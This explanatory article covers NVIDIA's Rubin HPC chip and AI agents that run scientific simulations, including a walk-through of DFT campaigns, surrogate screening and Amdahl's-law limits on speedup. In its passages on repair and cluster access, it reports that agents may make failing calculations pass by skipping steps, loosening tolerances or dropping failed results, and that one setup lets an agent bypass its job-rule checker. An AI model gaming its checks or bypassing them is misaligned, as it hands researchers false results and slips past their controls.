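# NVIDIA's "agentic HPC" pitch for the Rubin HPC chip and AI-driven science

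## What NVIDIA announced and what "agentic HPC" means

NVIDIA, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models, announced a processor called Rubin HPC on 16 November 2026 at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago. HPC stands for high-performance computing, which means running large calculations, mostly scientific simulations, on supercomputers. NVIDIA (2026) describes the chip as "a new GPU for science, engineering, and analytics". It will join the Vera Rubin platform, the company's 2026 family of processors, networking and racks. NVIDIA expects to have the chip ready in 2028.

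NVIDIA's pitch for Rubin HPC emphasized AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, running code and reading the results. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a statement from Ian Buck, NVIDIA's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, saying, "For agents tackling science and engineering, faster simulation means faster discovery." Buck added that Rubin HPC speeds up the simulations agents use to test ideas and choose what to do next.

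TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument about demand behind that sentence. Agents let a research team consider far more candidate materials, molecules and designs than its members could examine themselves. Someone still has to simulate each candidate before anyone pays for an experiment or a prototype, so using more agents increases the demand for simulations and for the kind of hardware NVIDIA sells.

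### Simulations, GPUs, FP64 and agents

A simulation calculates how a physical system changes, in many small steps. Take heat spreading along a metal bar. The program divides the bar into short cells and stores a temperature for each one. To move the clock forward a little, it replaces the temperature uᵢ of cell i with

uᵢ + r(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)

where r depends on the metal, the width of the cells and the length of the time step. A cell colder than its neighbours warms up and a hotter one cools down. The program does this for every cell, then starts again for the next moment in time. A weather model works in much the same spirit, with wind, pressure and moisture in three dimensions and far harder equations.

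The work grows quickly with detail. When simulating heat in a three-dimensional solid, halving the cell width gives eight times as many cells, and this simple method stays stable only if each time step is a quarter as long, so the total work goes up 32-fold. Scientists therefore need supercomputers, which are large groups of computers (nodes) on a fast shared network. Each node updates one block of cells and swaps the values at its edges with the nodes that hold the neighbouring blocks.

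The processor in an ordinary computer, the CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores (88 in NVIDIA's Vera CPU), and each can follow its own instructions. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units, and large groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers at the same time. The heat calculation suits a GPU well because the same formula applies to every cell. NVIDIA calls its general-purpose arithmetic units CUDA cores. Its GPUs also contain Tensor cores, which only multiply matrices. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in language models, but not in many simulations.

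Many simulations also need far more precise arithmetic than language models do. FP64, or double precision, stores a number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 decimal digits. FP32 uses half the bits and gives about seven. Adding 1 to 100 million in FP32 still gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Over millions of time steps, such errors can accumulate until the result is useless, which is why these simulations need FP64. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists the current Rubin GPU at 50,000 trillion operations a second in a 4-bit format for running AI models, compared with 33 trillion in FP64.

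Scientists usually share a supercomputer. To run a program, they write a short script that states which program to run, how many nodes it needs and for how long, and submit it to a batch scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. The scheduler ranks jobs by priority, starts each one when enough nodes are free, and stops it if it exceeds its time limit. A job can spend longer in the queue than it takes to run. Slurm, which NVIDIA now develops, is a widely used scheduler.

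An agent works in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes its next request based on that result. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes an agent that researches a company for an investor. The agent queries financial databases, searches news and filings, calls a second agent to compare the company with its peers, and writes a recommendation. A scientific agent's tools include a simulation program, and a single call to it may occupy many nodes for hours.

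### What NVIDIA disclosed about the chip

NVIDIA gave only one firm figure for the hardware. Rubin HPC will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores on a single GPU, a record for the company and, by TechSpot's calculation, at least 74% more than the 28,672 on the Rubin GPU already in production. NVIDIA also named two features. "Sparse data acceleration" is supposed to keep the cores supplied when a program needs values scattered through a huge dataset, and seventh-generation NVLink connects GPUs. The company calls the result a "balanced design", meaning that data movement grows along with arithmetic.

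According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026), each node will hold two Vera CPUs and four Rubin HPC GPUs, for a total of more than 200,000 CUDA cores.

Most of what a supercomputing centre would want to know before ordering is missing. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, lists memory, FP64, power and price as undisclosed, and TechSpot adds memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory. Set beside the current Rubin GPU, the gaps look like this:

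| | Rubin GPU (in production) | Rubin HPC (2028) |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 28,672 | more than 50,000 |
| Memory | 288 GB | undisclosed |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | undisclosed |
| FP64 speed | 33 trillion operations/s | undisclosed |
| Link between GPUs | NVLink 6, 3.6 TB/s | NVLink 7, speed undisclosed |

NVIDIA's silence on FP64 has drawn the most attention. ServerNews points out that NVIDIA has recently made little progress in native FP64 and has instead relied on emulating it with Tensor cores. Nobody outside the company knows whether Rubin HPC reverses that. Its rival AMD argued at the same conference that emulated FP64 suits few HPC workloads. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) covers AMD's case for its own MI430X chip.

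On its conference page, NVIDIA promises "3x the performance of Blackwell", the generation before Rubin. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*, reproduces a post on X in which the company repeats the figure. The figure is hard to interpret because NVIDIA doesn't name a simulation code, a precision or a particular Blackwell product. Blackwell chips range from the small GB10, which NVIDIA supplied for a hackathon before the conference, to large data-centre parts. Tripling the FP64 performance of one would be a very different achievement from tripling the performance of another at a lower precision. Nobody has measured a speedup, and until NVIDIA specifies a workload, the figure is a target for a product two years away.

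The trade press has filled some of the gaps with inference, and its accounts disagree. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, infers from the core count that the package contains four separate pieces of silicon. TechSpot also thinks several pieces are likely, but notes that NVIDIA has not confirmed any layout and that its picture of the chip does not appear to show one. Reports also differ on the speed of the existing NVLink 6. Lilly gives 3 terabytes a second per GPU, TechSpot and Wccftech give 3.6 terabytes, and Deutscher gives 3.6 terabits, which is an eighth as much and looks like a slip. ServerNews gives 3.6 terabytes for NVLink 7, based on earlier reports, although NVIDIA gave no number. ServerNews also warns that the product could change or disappear before 2028, since NVIDIA has already changed its plans for Rubin CPX, another announced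 chip.

### Three meanings of "agentic HPC"

The phrase "agentic HPC workloads" comes from the headline of Kampman's report on the launch. It does not appear on NVIDIA's conference page, but the page mentions agents often, and the talks it advertises use the term for at least three activities that otherwise have little in common.

**Agents that operate simulations** do the job of a computational scientist. They set up a run, launch it, read the output and choose the next run. This is agentic HPC in the strict sense, and Buck's statement describes this kind. The SC26 programme included a tutorial on building agentic systems for science and a talk from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons and research laboratory, on agentic workflows for cancer drug discovery.

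**Supercomputers can run the agents' language models.** Every step an agent takes requires a language model to produce text, which also takes computing power, often a lot of it. Citing data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, NVIDIA says agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a simple chat request. NVIDIA's main product for this is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 ordinary Rubin GPUs. On the day it announced Rubin HPC, NVIDIA published a separate post on its *Data Center / Cloud* blog about that rack's lead in "agentic inference" (inference means running a trained model). One session at SC26 covered offering such model services on academic supercomputers.

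**Some agents write or tune scientific code.** An NVIDIA engineer spoke on using agentic AI to develop software around MPI, the standard that supercomputer nodes use to exchange data, and another session covered numerical linear algebra "in the age of coding agents". Such an agent may never run a scientific study, but if it makes a weather code twice as fast, every later user, most of them people, benefits from the faster code.

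NVIDIA has tended to sell all of this as one thing. According to TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin*, at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in June 2026 NVIDIA described a combined set of products that lets AI "co-scientists" plan experiments, write and run code, and merge simulation, AI and analytics into single workflows. The same month, NVIDIA announced Veritas, a Los Alamos system with Rubin GPUs and separate groups of Vera CPUs, and described it as "designed for agents", which a buyer could reasonably take to mean any of the three.

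These activities put different loads on the hardware. A language model needs fast low-precision matrix multiplication and a lot of memory. A simulation may need FP64 arithmetic and quick access to scattered data. A coding agent needs a language model, a compiler and enough time on the target machine to check that the new code is correct and faster.

Rubin HPC addresses only the simulation half of the first activity, in which agents operate simulations. Lilly describes the chip as tailored to HPC rather than mainly to training and running AI models. NVIDIA's short entry for Rubin HPC on its conference page does not mention agents, although the neighbouring entries for a science model and for software libraries do. The chip will run a climate model equally fast whether an agent or a person submitted the job. For coding agents, it is another machine to write code for. The agents' own language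 models will presumably keep running on the ordinary Rubin GPUs and their successors, in the same building or elsewhere.

### The claims inside the pitch

"Faster simulation means faster discovery" sounds like a single claim. It needs at least four to hold:

1. Agents will run many simulations, far more than scientists run now.
2. The speed of those simulations is what holds the agents back.
3. Rubin HPC removes that limit.
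4. Better science follows.

NVIDIA's case for the growth in simulations rests on reasoning, and the company gives no count of the jobs that agents start today. The reasoning is weak where it assumes that every candidate needs a full simulation. Researchers can also train a surrogate model, a neural network that approximates a simulation with a fraction of the computing, and run full simulations only on the candidates that pass this first screen. Many HPC centres also have a fixed limit on electrical power, as NVIDIA acknowledges in a post from the same week, and a centre at its limit cannot run ten times as many simulations just because agents have proposed them.

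How much a faster chip speeds up an agent's work depends on how much of the agent's time goes to simulation. If simulation takes up a share p of each round of work, and a new chip makes it s times as fast, the whole round runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast (Amdahl's law). With the threefold gain NVIDIA claims, a round runs 2.5 times as fast if simulation fills 90% of it, 1.5 times as fast if it fills half, and about 1.15 times as fast if it fills a fifth. The rest of the round is spent running the language model, waiting in the queue, and waiting for any person who has to approve a step or make a sample in a laboratory.

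The value of a faster chip also depends on whether the simulations can run independently. If an agent has a list of 10,000 molecules and the runs do not depend on one another, three Blackwell GPUs finish the list as quickly as one chip that is three times as fast. The choice then depends on the cost and energy per simulation, and NVIDIA has published neither a price nor a power figure for Rubin HPC. If each result determines the next run, extra GPUs help much less and the speed of a single run matters a great deal. The argument about screening more candidates mostly concerns independent runs, while Buck's remark about guiding an agent's next steps fits sequential runs. The case for the chip looks stronger for sequential runs, provided the threefold gain holds for the code in question.

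The step to better science is the largest and depends least on hardware. A simulation with a wrong boundary condition or too coarse a grid gives a wrong answer at any speed, and an agent that fails to notice will base its next run on that answer. A supercomputing centre can count how many more candidates it tests in a week, but whether more of them work in the laboratory has to be measured separately. That depends on how well agents set up and check their runs.

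Some of the four claims could be true while others are false. Rubin HPC could be an excellent simulation chip even if agents never submit more than a small fraction of the jobs. ServerNews reads the launch mainly as NVIDIA's return to traditional HPC after years of building for AI. Agents could also do good computational science on machines that laboratories already own, well before 2028.

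## How an AI agent runs a simulation, step by step

Agents already run long simulation campaigns on existing machines. From 16 October to 19 November 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and NVIDIA had a team of agents search for a better molecular qubit, a molecule that stores quantum information in the spin of an electron. *El Agente en acción* (Gustin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the search in enough detail to follow an agent through every step.

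An electron's spin loses energy to the vibrations of the surrounding crystal, and the researchers wanted to slow that loss. They started from a vanadium salt whose spin lasts 3.37 microseconds at room temperature. In this salt a negative ion carries the spin, and positive ions, called counterions, balance its charge. Chemists can replace atoms on either kind of ion, but the effect on the spin is hard to guess. A bulkier atom changes how the ions pack together, which changes how the crystal vibrates and therefore how fast the spin loses energy, and each of these steps needs its own simulation.

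### One trip around the loop

The language model usually runs on GPUs in a remote data centre, while the simulation runs on a supercomputer, so one cycle of the loop can use several kinds of hardware.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Hardware | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a candidate | Goal, earlier results, papers | A structure to test | GPUs running the language model | An idea that papers already cover |
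| Pick a method | Candidate and target property | A list of calculations | Language-model GPUs | Missing physics, such as magnetism |
| Write input files | The plan and earlier outputs | Input files and a job script | Language-model GPUs or an ordinary CPU | Valid files for the wrong problem |
| Submit and wait | Job script | A place in the queue, then a start | The scheduler's server | Long waits, a poor resource request |
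| Run and watch | Input files | Logs and raw results | Supercomputer CPUs or GPUs | The calculation stalls or hits its time limit |
| Repair | Logs and error messages | New settings and a new job | Language-model GPUs | A fix that weakens the calculation |
| Analyse | Raw results | A value for the property | CPUs and language-model GPUs | A finished run with a wrong answer |
| Choose what comes next | The value and the forecast | A new candidate, or a stop | Language-model GPUs | Ignoring or over-reading a result |

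In the Toronto search, a "discovery agent" running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read a record of all earlier results and proposed new changes. By the fifth round it had results for two related salts. Chlorine on the counterion had left the spin-carrying ion nearly flat, while bromine had bent it and shortened the calculated lifetime. The agent picked iodine, the next heavier element in the same family, and recorded its prediction of another short lifetime before the calculation began. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any result afterwards, so the recorded prediction lets the researchers check the agent's reasoning against the result.

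The quality of a proposal depends heavily on what the agent can look up. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a solar-cell material that nobody had yet tried in a cell. With web search alone, the agent took a minute to suggest a compound already discussed in the literature. With a database of about 15 million earlier calculations, it found a compound that chemists had made once, in 2011, and it found no report of a solar cell that used it. Each answer came from a single run, so the comparison is only an illustration.

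Next, the agent turns the candidate into a list of calculations. In chemistry and materials science, most of these use density functional theory (DFT), which calculates how electrons are distributed around a group of atoms and uses that to find the energy and forces. Even a simple property takes several DFT runs. The first moves the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish (a relaxation), and later ones calculate the property itself. *AutoDFT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the planning between two agents. One lists the steps without any numbers, and the other fills in the settings for each step only after the previous step has finished. In the paper's example, a thin slab of nickel, a plan with every setting fixed in advance may relax the slab as if it were a solid block, leave out its magnetism, and fail before reaching the property the user asked for.

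The input files are plain text. VASP, a widely used DFT program, needs four: the positions of the atoms, the numerical settings, a grid of sampling points, and a description of each element's inner electrons. In AutoDFT, an ordinary program writes these files from the settings the agent chooses, which removes one source of formatting errors, but the agent can still choose poor settings. In tests for *TritonDFT* (2026), the strongest language models divided the work among processors well enough to make runs up to 16.1% faster than the default, but weaker models made runs slower, for example by using too many processes on a small problem.

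An agent on a workstation can try something, read the error and try again, but on a supercomputer each attempt may spend hours in a queue. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent do a dry run first, in which the simulation program reads and checks its inputs, reports the resources the full run would need and stops. A dry run catches missing files and inconsistent settings using almost no computing time. It can't guarantee good science, though, because a valid set of inputs may still combine approximations that shouldn't be used together.

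The agent can stop while a job waits or runs. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent ends its turn after submitting a job and uses no tokens until the job is done. In the Toronto search, a small program restarted the discovery agent whenever a job finished. Of the 1,365 times any agent started work, 1,279 were restarts from a condensed record of what had happened before. Anything missing from that record is lost to the next step, so the record is one of the more fragile parts of a long campaign.

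The job also needs monitoring while it runs. A single VASP job can take more than 10 hours, even on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Calling a language model every few minutes would be expensive, so AutoDFT has a simple program read the log every ten minutes and look for known signs of trouble, such as an energy that oscillates instead of settling. A typical relaxation involves about 50 of these checks and one to four calls to the language model.

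If the run fails, AutoDFT gives a recovery agent the settings, the logs and the history of earlier repairs, and allows three retries per step. The agent in *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), which runs the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS, passes every earlier script and error to a second language model. Without this history, the model may suggest a repair that has already failed.

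An agent can also introduce errors that are hard to notice when it repairs a calculation, because the easiest way to get the calculation to finish is often to make it less demanding. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) says an agent must not succeed by skipping required calculations, loosening an error tolerance or leaving out failed results. It also recommends keeping the acceptance test somewhere the agent can't edit it.

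A run that finishes normally can still give a wrong answer. In AutoDFT, another agent judges whether each result is physically plausible, then accepts it, repeats the step or changes the plan. Without that agent, the system solved 28 of 34 benchmark tasks instead of 31. The Toronto group was stricter, allowing only a fixed numerical program to enter a lifetime in the record, after recalculating it from the underlying data. That protects the record from misread numbers, but not from an inaccurate physical model. The calculated lifetime of the original salt was 1.76 microseconds, about half the measured value, so the researchers compared candidates with the calculated lifetime rather than the measured one.

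The agent had predicted that iodine would shorten the lifetime, but this was true only when the crystal's vibrations were broad. When they were sharply defined, iodine lengthened the lifetime by 22% to 53%. That made the iodine salt, which the agent had expected to fail, one of the two best candidates in the search. The group has not yet measured the salt's lifetime in a laboratory.

The whole search took 13,712 jobs and 18,028 tool calls, and produced lifetimes for 14 new designs. A human investigator set the goal and approved each extension of the search. *MatHarness* (2026) reports another materials campaign with 16 human interventions and 13,679 tool calls for 229 simulation runs, or about 60 calls per run. Most of these calls were shell commands and file edits.

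### Full simulations and surrogate models

Agents usually screen their candidates with a surrogate model and run the full simulation only on those that survive.

In the Toronto search, a generative model produced 6,798 possible crystal packings for 22 different counterions. A surrogate then estimated the forces on the atoms, relaxed each packing and ranked the results. At most 15 packings per salt went on to DFT, and only the best of those went through the computationally demanding calculation of the crystal's vibrations. Generating and screening the packings, along with related tests, took 141 GPU-hours. The whole campaign used 673,419 CPU core-hours, equivalent to running about 800 cores continuously for five weeks, and the vibration calculations accounted for the largest share.

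Suppose an agent screens N candidates with a surrogate that takes c GPU-hours per candidate, then runs the full simulation, which takes C GPU-hours, on the share q that passes. The total is N(c + qC) GPU-hours instead of NC. With 10,000 candidates, c = 0.01, C = 10 and a 1% pass rate, the total falls from 100,000 GPU-hours to 1,100. Training the surrogate adds to this total unless somebody else has already done it.

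How far an agent can trust a surrogate depends mainly on how the surrogate's error compares with the difference the agent needs to detect. Pires and colleagues included each tool's typical error in the description that the agent reads. One of their surrogates predicts a material's band gap, which determines how much sunlight it can absorb, with an average error of 0.17 electronvolts (eV). The researchers later asked for a compound with a gap between 1.3 and 1.6 eV, a range less than twice as wide as that error. The agent estimated that its top candidate's gap was between 1.0 and 1.6 eV and asked for a more accurate calculation before any experiment. When the researchers ran it, they got 0.98 eV for the top candidate, too low to be useful, and 1.63 eV for the agent's backup, which became the better candidate.

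Sometimes the same comparison rules out simulation altogether. The agent also found a barium zirconium sulfide that appeared stable in calculations, but the deciding energy difference was 18 meV (thousandths of an eV) per atom, while DFT energies for sulfides are typically off by 83 meV per atom. A faster computer would not have helped, so the agent proposed a laboratory test instead.

Other systems can run simulations at several levels of accuracy. *GRACE* (2026), an agent for designing particle physics experiments, can choose a fast approximate simulation, a detailed one that takes 50 times as much computing, or a complete one that takes 500 times as much. It starts with the fast one and moves up when the task involves physics that the fast one leaves out, or when a check fails. Researchers used multi-level methods long before language models. *Chrono::Ray* (2026), a framework for simulating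 mechanical systems, describes a related technique called adaptive sampling, which uses early results to focus the next runs on regions where the surrogate's predictions are least certain.

When a surrogate screens candidates, it can pass a bad one or reject a good one. The full simulation catches the first mistake. For example, one Toronto candidate had a longer lifetime in a simplified calculation that covered only some of the crystal's vibrations, but lost that advantage when the group included the rest. The second mistake goes unnoticed because nobody runs the full simulation on rejected candidates. Running it on a random sample of them would give an estimate of how often the surrogate rejects good ones.

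An agent can also train a surrogate badly. In *MatClaw* (2026), an agent built one by training several models, finding atomic arrangements for which their predictions differed, labelling those with a more accurate method and training again. It finished in 44 minutes and recovered from a database error. But it had sampled too narrow a range of arrangements because it lacked a specialist's sense of how long such simulations need to run. The researchers had it study a published paper on the method before the next attempt.

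Better screening can also reduce the total number of simulations. Annie Ma-Weaver, who heads HPC products at Google Cloud, describes engineers who use AI to identify parameters that don't matter and then skip those simulations, "thereby reducing the total simulation time" (Knight, 2026, *HPC meets AI agents as Google Cloud targets time to discovery*). Google, like NVIDIA, sells computing, so the remark goes somewhat against its interest. Agents will probably lead to more simulations in some fields and fewer in others.

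### What a language model adds to older automation

Scientists automated simulations long before they had agents. The simplest tool is a fixed workflow script, in which an expert writes down the steps, the settings and a rule for each error they expect. Scripts take little compute to run and do the same thing every time, and scientists have used them to build materials databases with millions of entries. They break when something happens that the expert did not foresee.

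Yang and colleagues compared the three approaches on 34 DFT tasks. Hand-written templates solved 23, a language model that planned everything in advance solved 28, and the full loop solved 32. The templates were already reliable for several routine kinds of calculation, and most of the improvement came in calculations with many stages, where a good setting for one stage depends on the result of the previous one.

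The extra reasoning cost very little. In a comparison using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full loop used about $45 of GPU time and about 50 cents' worth of tokens per task. A few more calls to the language model save far more than they cost if they prevent even one wasted simulation.

A parameter sweep runs the simulation for every combination of settings on a grid. It needs no intelligence and parallelises perfectly, but five parameters with ten values each require 100,000 runs, and the sweep doesn't use results from earlier runs to choose later ones.

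Bayesian optimisation is a much stronger competitor. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives every untested candidate x a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The program then tests the candidate with the highest score, for instance μ(x) + κσ(x), where a larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty. This method can find good candidates in few tests, which is useful when each test takes a lot of computing time. Someone first has to define the quantities that may vary and the number to maximise.

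Language models seem to be worse at this part of the job. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues replaced the measured outcomes with randomly shuffled ones. The agents did about as well as before, which suggests that they chose candidates from what they had learned in training and hardly used the new data. In a separate catalyst search with 25 adjustable quantities, a language model kept to a narrow group of recipes and made errors that only human inspection caught. Human experts, also limited to 160 experiments, found a better catalyst but needed 34.7 hours of thinking, compared with about one hour for the agent.

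Möller and colleagues combine the two methods. Their agent writes a program that runs Bayesian optimisation, and the program repeats the loop with consistent settings until something needs interpretation. In one test, the program adjusted a liquid mixture to reach a target contact angle (a measure of how far a droplet spreads). The agent noticed that a measurement had gone wrong partway through and corrected it. Later it concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing them, whereas an optimiser alone would have kept searching the same ingredients.

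That seems to me the right division of labour as the evidence stands.

A language model can turn a plain-language request into a working set of calculations, interpret an error message that no rule covers, and change the question based on the results. It also saves a lot of routine labour. The PhD-level practitioners surveyed for *TritonDFT* set up less than one DFT workflow an hour by hand. A script is still better for running the same calculation on 10,000 materials.

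### Connecting agents to supercomputers

Many systems connect a language model to its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe what a tool is called, what it does and which inputs it takes. In *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing*, Pan, Chard and colleagues (2025) put thin MCP layers on top of services that research centres already run, such as those for moving files and running functions remotely.

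Dawson and colleagues give the language model a narrow connection to Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. A researcher writes a job-script template with a few blanks, such as the number of nodes and threads. The model can fill in the blanks but has no direct access to the shell or the scheduler. With this approach, every new variant of a method needs another tool, so LARA-HPC also lets the agent write new code. That code has to pass the checks and the dry run before it reaches the machine.

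ASCEND takes a looser approach. The agent runs on the researcher's laptop and reaches the cluster through the researcher's own login, so the computing centre doesn't have to install anything. This also means the agent can do almost anything the researcher can. ASCEND includes a program that checks job requests against local rules, but the agent can bypass it and submit jobs directly.

In large campaigns, an agent that calls its tools one at a time leaves most of a supercomputer idle. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (Pham, Tummalapalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The system searches for porous crystals that can collect water from air. A planner agent divides the list of crystals among several executor agents, which call simulation tools through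 MCP. Each call creates a task for Parsl, a workflow manager that spreads tasks over the nodes and handles failures, and the executors can request the next task without waiting for the last one to finish. The system ran on up to 256 nodes. In 4 of 25 runs, the language model wrote an invalid tool request that stopped the whole workflow, and the researchers had to start again from the original question.

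This was essentially a parameter sweep with a plain-language front end. A fixed Parsl script could have launched the same simulations, because no result changed what ran next.

Academy, a software layer from the University of Chicago and Argonne, is for campaigns that span several machines. *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents* (Kamatar, Pauloski et al., 2025) uses "agent" more broadly, for any program that keeps its own data and acts without constant instructions, with or without a language model. Each agent has a mailbox that holds its messages if it goes offline when its batch job ends, and keeps them until it returns.

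The researchers tested Academy on a search for crystals that capture carbon dioxide, using six agents on three systems. One agent generated building blocks and another assembled them into crystals. A third tested the crystals' stability on Aurora, which has more GPUs per node than the older Polaris. A fourth ran DFT on Polaris, because the researchers couldn't get the DFT program to build on Aurora. The other two ran on cloud computers, where one estimated carbon dioxide uptake and the other maintained the database. The DFT agent's jobs expired every 60 minutes, and each time it requested new ones and restarted the interrupted work. An earlier version of the same search ran as one large job on Polaris and left the GPUs idle whenever a step needed only CPUs.

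Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since used Academy with language models in a working experiment on plants. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that talks with biologists from a cloud server and another that runs on the Frontier supercomputer. The biologist confirms a plan before it runs on Frontier's GPUs.

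### How much time a faster chip saves

A faster chip shortens only the simulation part of the loop, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. In an illustrative 100-minute cycle, simulation takes 60 minutes, queueing 20, the language model 10 and analysis 10. Doubling the simulation speed cuts the cycle to 70 minutes, making it 1.43 times as fast. The threefold speedup that NVIDIA promises would cut it to 60 minutes, or 1.67 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast chip would leave the other 40 minutes, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 2.5 times.

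When an agent tests candidates in batches, the gain from a faster chip depends on the number of nodes. Suppose the agent proposes 20 candidates at once, and the queue, language model and analysis still take 40 minutes for the whole batch. With 20 nodes, all the simulations run at the same time. The cycle still takes 100 minutes, and a chip that is twice as fast still cuts it to 70, but each cycle now yields 20 results. With a single node, the 60-minute simulations run one after another, and the cycle takes 1,240 minutes. Doubling the chip's speed cuts that to 640 minutes, a gain of 1.94 times, and so would adding a second node with the old chip.

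When an agent chooses candidates in a batch, it can't use the results from one to choose another. The Toronto agent, for example, picked iodine only after seeing the results for chlorine and bromine. The language model can also limit the pace. If it needs 10 minutes for each candidate separately, one agent can supply only six candidates an hour, which six nodes at the old speed can handle.

Few groups have published measurements of how much time each step takes, and their results vary widely. In *QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026), an agent that studies models of quantum materials, simulation took 38% of the time with a language model on local GPUs and 70% with a faster one in the cloud. Doubling the simulation speed would make the local version 1.23 times as fast and the cloud version 1.54 times as fast. Switching to the cloud model cut the total time by two thirds, while faster simulation alone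 could have cut the local version's time by at most 38%.

On Aurora, each simulation took between 1,600 and 4,400 seconds, while the agents added only 60 to 90 seconds to a campaign of an hour and a half or more. Nearly all the time saved by faster simulations would therefore come off the campaign's total. The same is probably true of AutoDFT's long VASP jobs once they start. By contrast, Claude Code found its solar-cell material in 4 minutes and 20 seconds, with 45 tool calls and no new full simulations. It relied on calculations that other people had finished years earlier.

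Waiting in the queue can take longer than all the other steps. Rosendo and colleagues report that analysing images of eight plants took about 5 minutes when GPUs were free and between 30 minutes and 2 hours when they were not. A short simulation would wait in the same queue. If computing takes 5 of the 30 minutes, an infinitely fast chip still leaves 25 minutes of waiting, so the answer arrives at most 1.2 times as fast. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* also describes queueing as often the longest part of a cycle on shared machines.

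Buck's claim that faster simulation means faster discovery therefore applies to long, accurate simulations on machines with short queues. Agents that rely on surrogate models, stored results or a crowded supercomputer may save more time with a faster language model or a shorter queue than with a new simulation chip.

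## The software and models NVIDIA offers to scientific agents

Rubin HPC will not reach customers before 2028. Meanwhile, NVIDIA is offering scientists and their agents software for the GPUs they already have. Most of it belongs to CUDA-X, the company's collection of GPU-accelerated libraries, which are sets of routines that other programs can call. At SC26, NVIDIA promoted the latest additions as tools that help "researchers and agents" cut their work from months to minutes.

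### Why an agent calls a library

The heat calculation from the start shows what a library saves. The simple method needs very short time steps to stay stable. An implicit method allows much longer ones, but it has to find all the new temperatures at once. In a three-dimensional block, the new temperature u′ᵢ of each cell must satisfy

(1 + 6r)u′ᵢ − r(sum of the six neighbours' new temperatures) = uᵢ

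A block with 100 cells along each side gives a million equations in a million unknowns. A full table of the coefficients would have a trillion entries and fill 8 terabytes in FP64. But each equation involves only seven cells, so nearly all the entries are zero, and the nonzero values fit in 56 megabytes.

An agent that writes its own solver might store the full table and run out of memory, or store only the useful entries but mix up two neighbours and produce a plausible but wrong temperature map. A library routine that thousands of people have already used makes both mistakes much less likely. The agent can call the routine in a few lines, so a human reviewer has less new code to check.

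CBINEWS's *NVIDIA 扩展 Agent Toolkit，重塑全球工程、设计与制造方式* (2026) describes two NVIDIA libraries for such systems of equations. cuDSS solves them directly by eliminating unknowns, which is robust but can take a lot of memory. The newer cuISS starts from a guess and improves it until the remaining error falls below a tolerance. A third library, cuEST, runs DFT and other quantum chemistry calculations. NVIDIA (2026) presents new FP64 routines for its matrix library, cuBLAS, and notes that many chemistry and materials programs also spend most of their time multiplying matrices.

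Even a correct routine returns a bad answer if the agent sets the tolerance too loosely or gets a boundary temperature wrong.

### How agents reach the routines

Any agent that can write Python can already call most of these libraries. In July 2026, NVIDIA made this easier by adding CUDA-X libraries and PhysicsNeMo, its software for training surrogate models, to its Agent Toolkit as ready-made tools and skills. IT-Online quotes Timothy Costa, who runs NVIDIA's computational engineering business, as saying that developers can now build "agentic engineers" that run complex simulations.

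A skill is a set of written instructions, often with example code, that the agent reads when a task requires the skill. Skills are especially useful for software released after the language model was trained, because the training data doesn't include the software's documentation.

NVIDIA did the same for biology in June with the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit. Its skills include predicting a protein's structure and estimating how a drug molecule fits into the protein. "Frontier models are the brains. BioNeMo is the scientific toolbox," NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a statement quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit for agentic life sciences*.

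In August, NVIDIA introduced SkillEvaluator, a program for measuring how well skills work. The company acknowledged that agents can waste steps even with capable models and well-documented NVIDIA libraries.

Some of the software accepts a narrower range of instructions. The telescope library cuPhoton.xBeam, for example, takes its instructions from a job file. NVIDIA (2026) describes how an agent could read the details stored with each recording, write the job file, start the run on a group of GPUs and monitor it. A file with a fixed set of fields is easier to check than a new program. Dawson and colleagues had their agent fill in blanks in a job script for much the same reason.

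### What the SC26 additions compute

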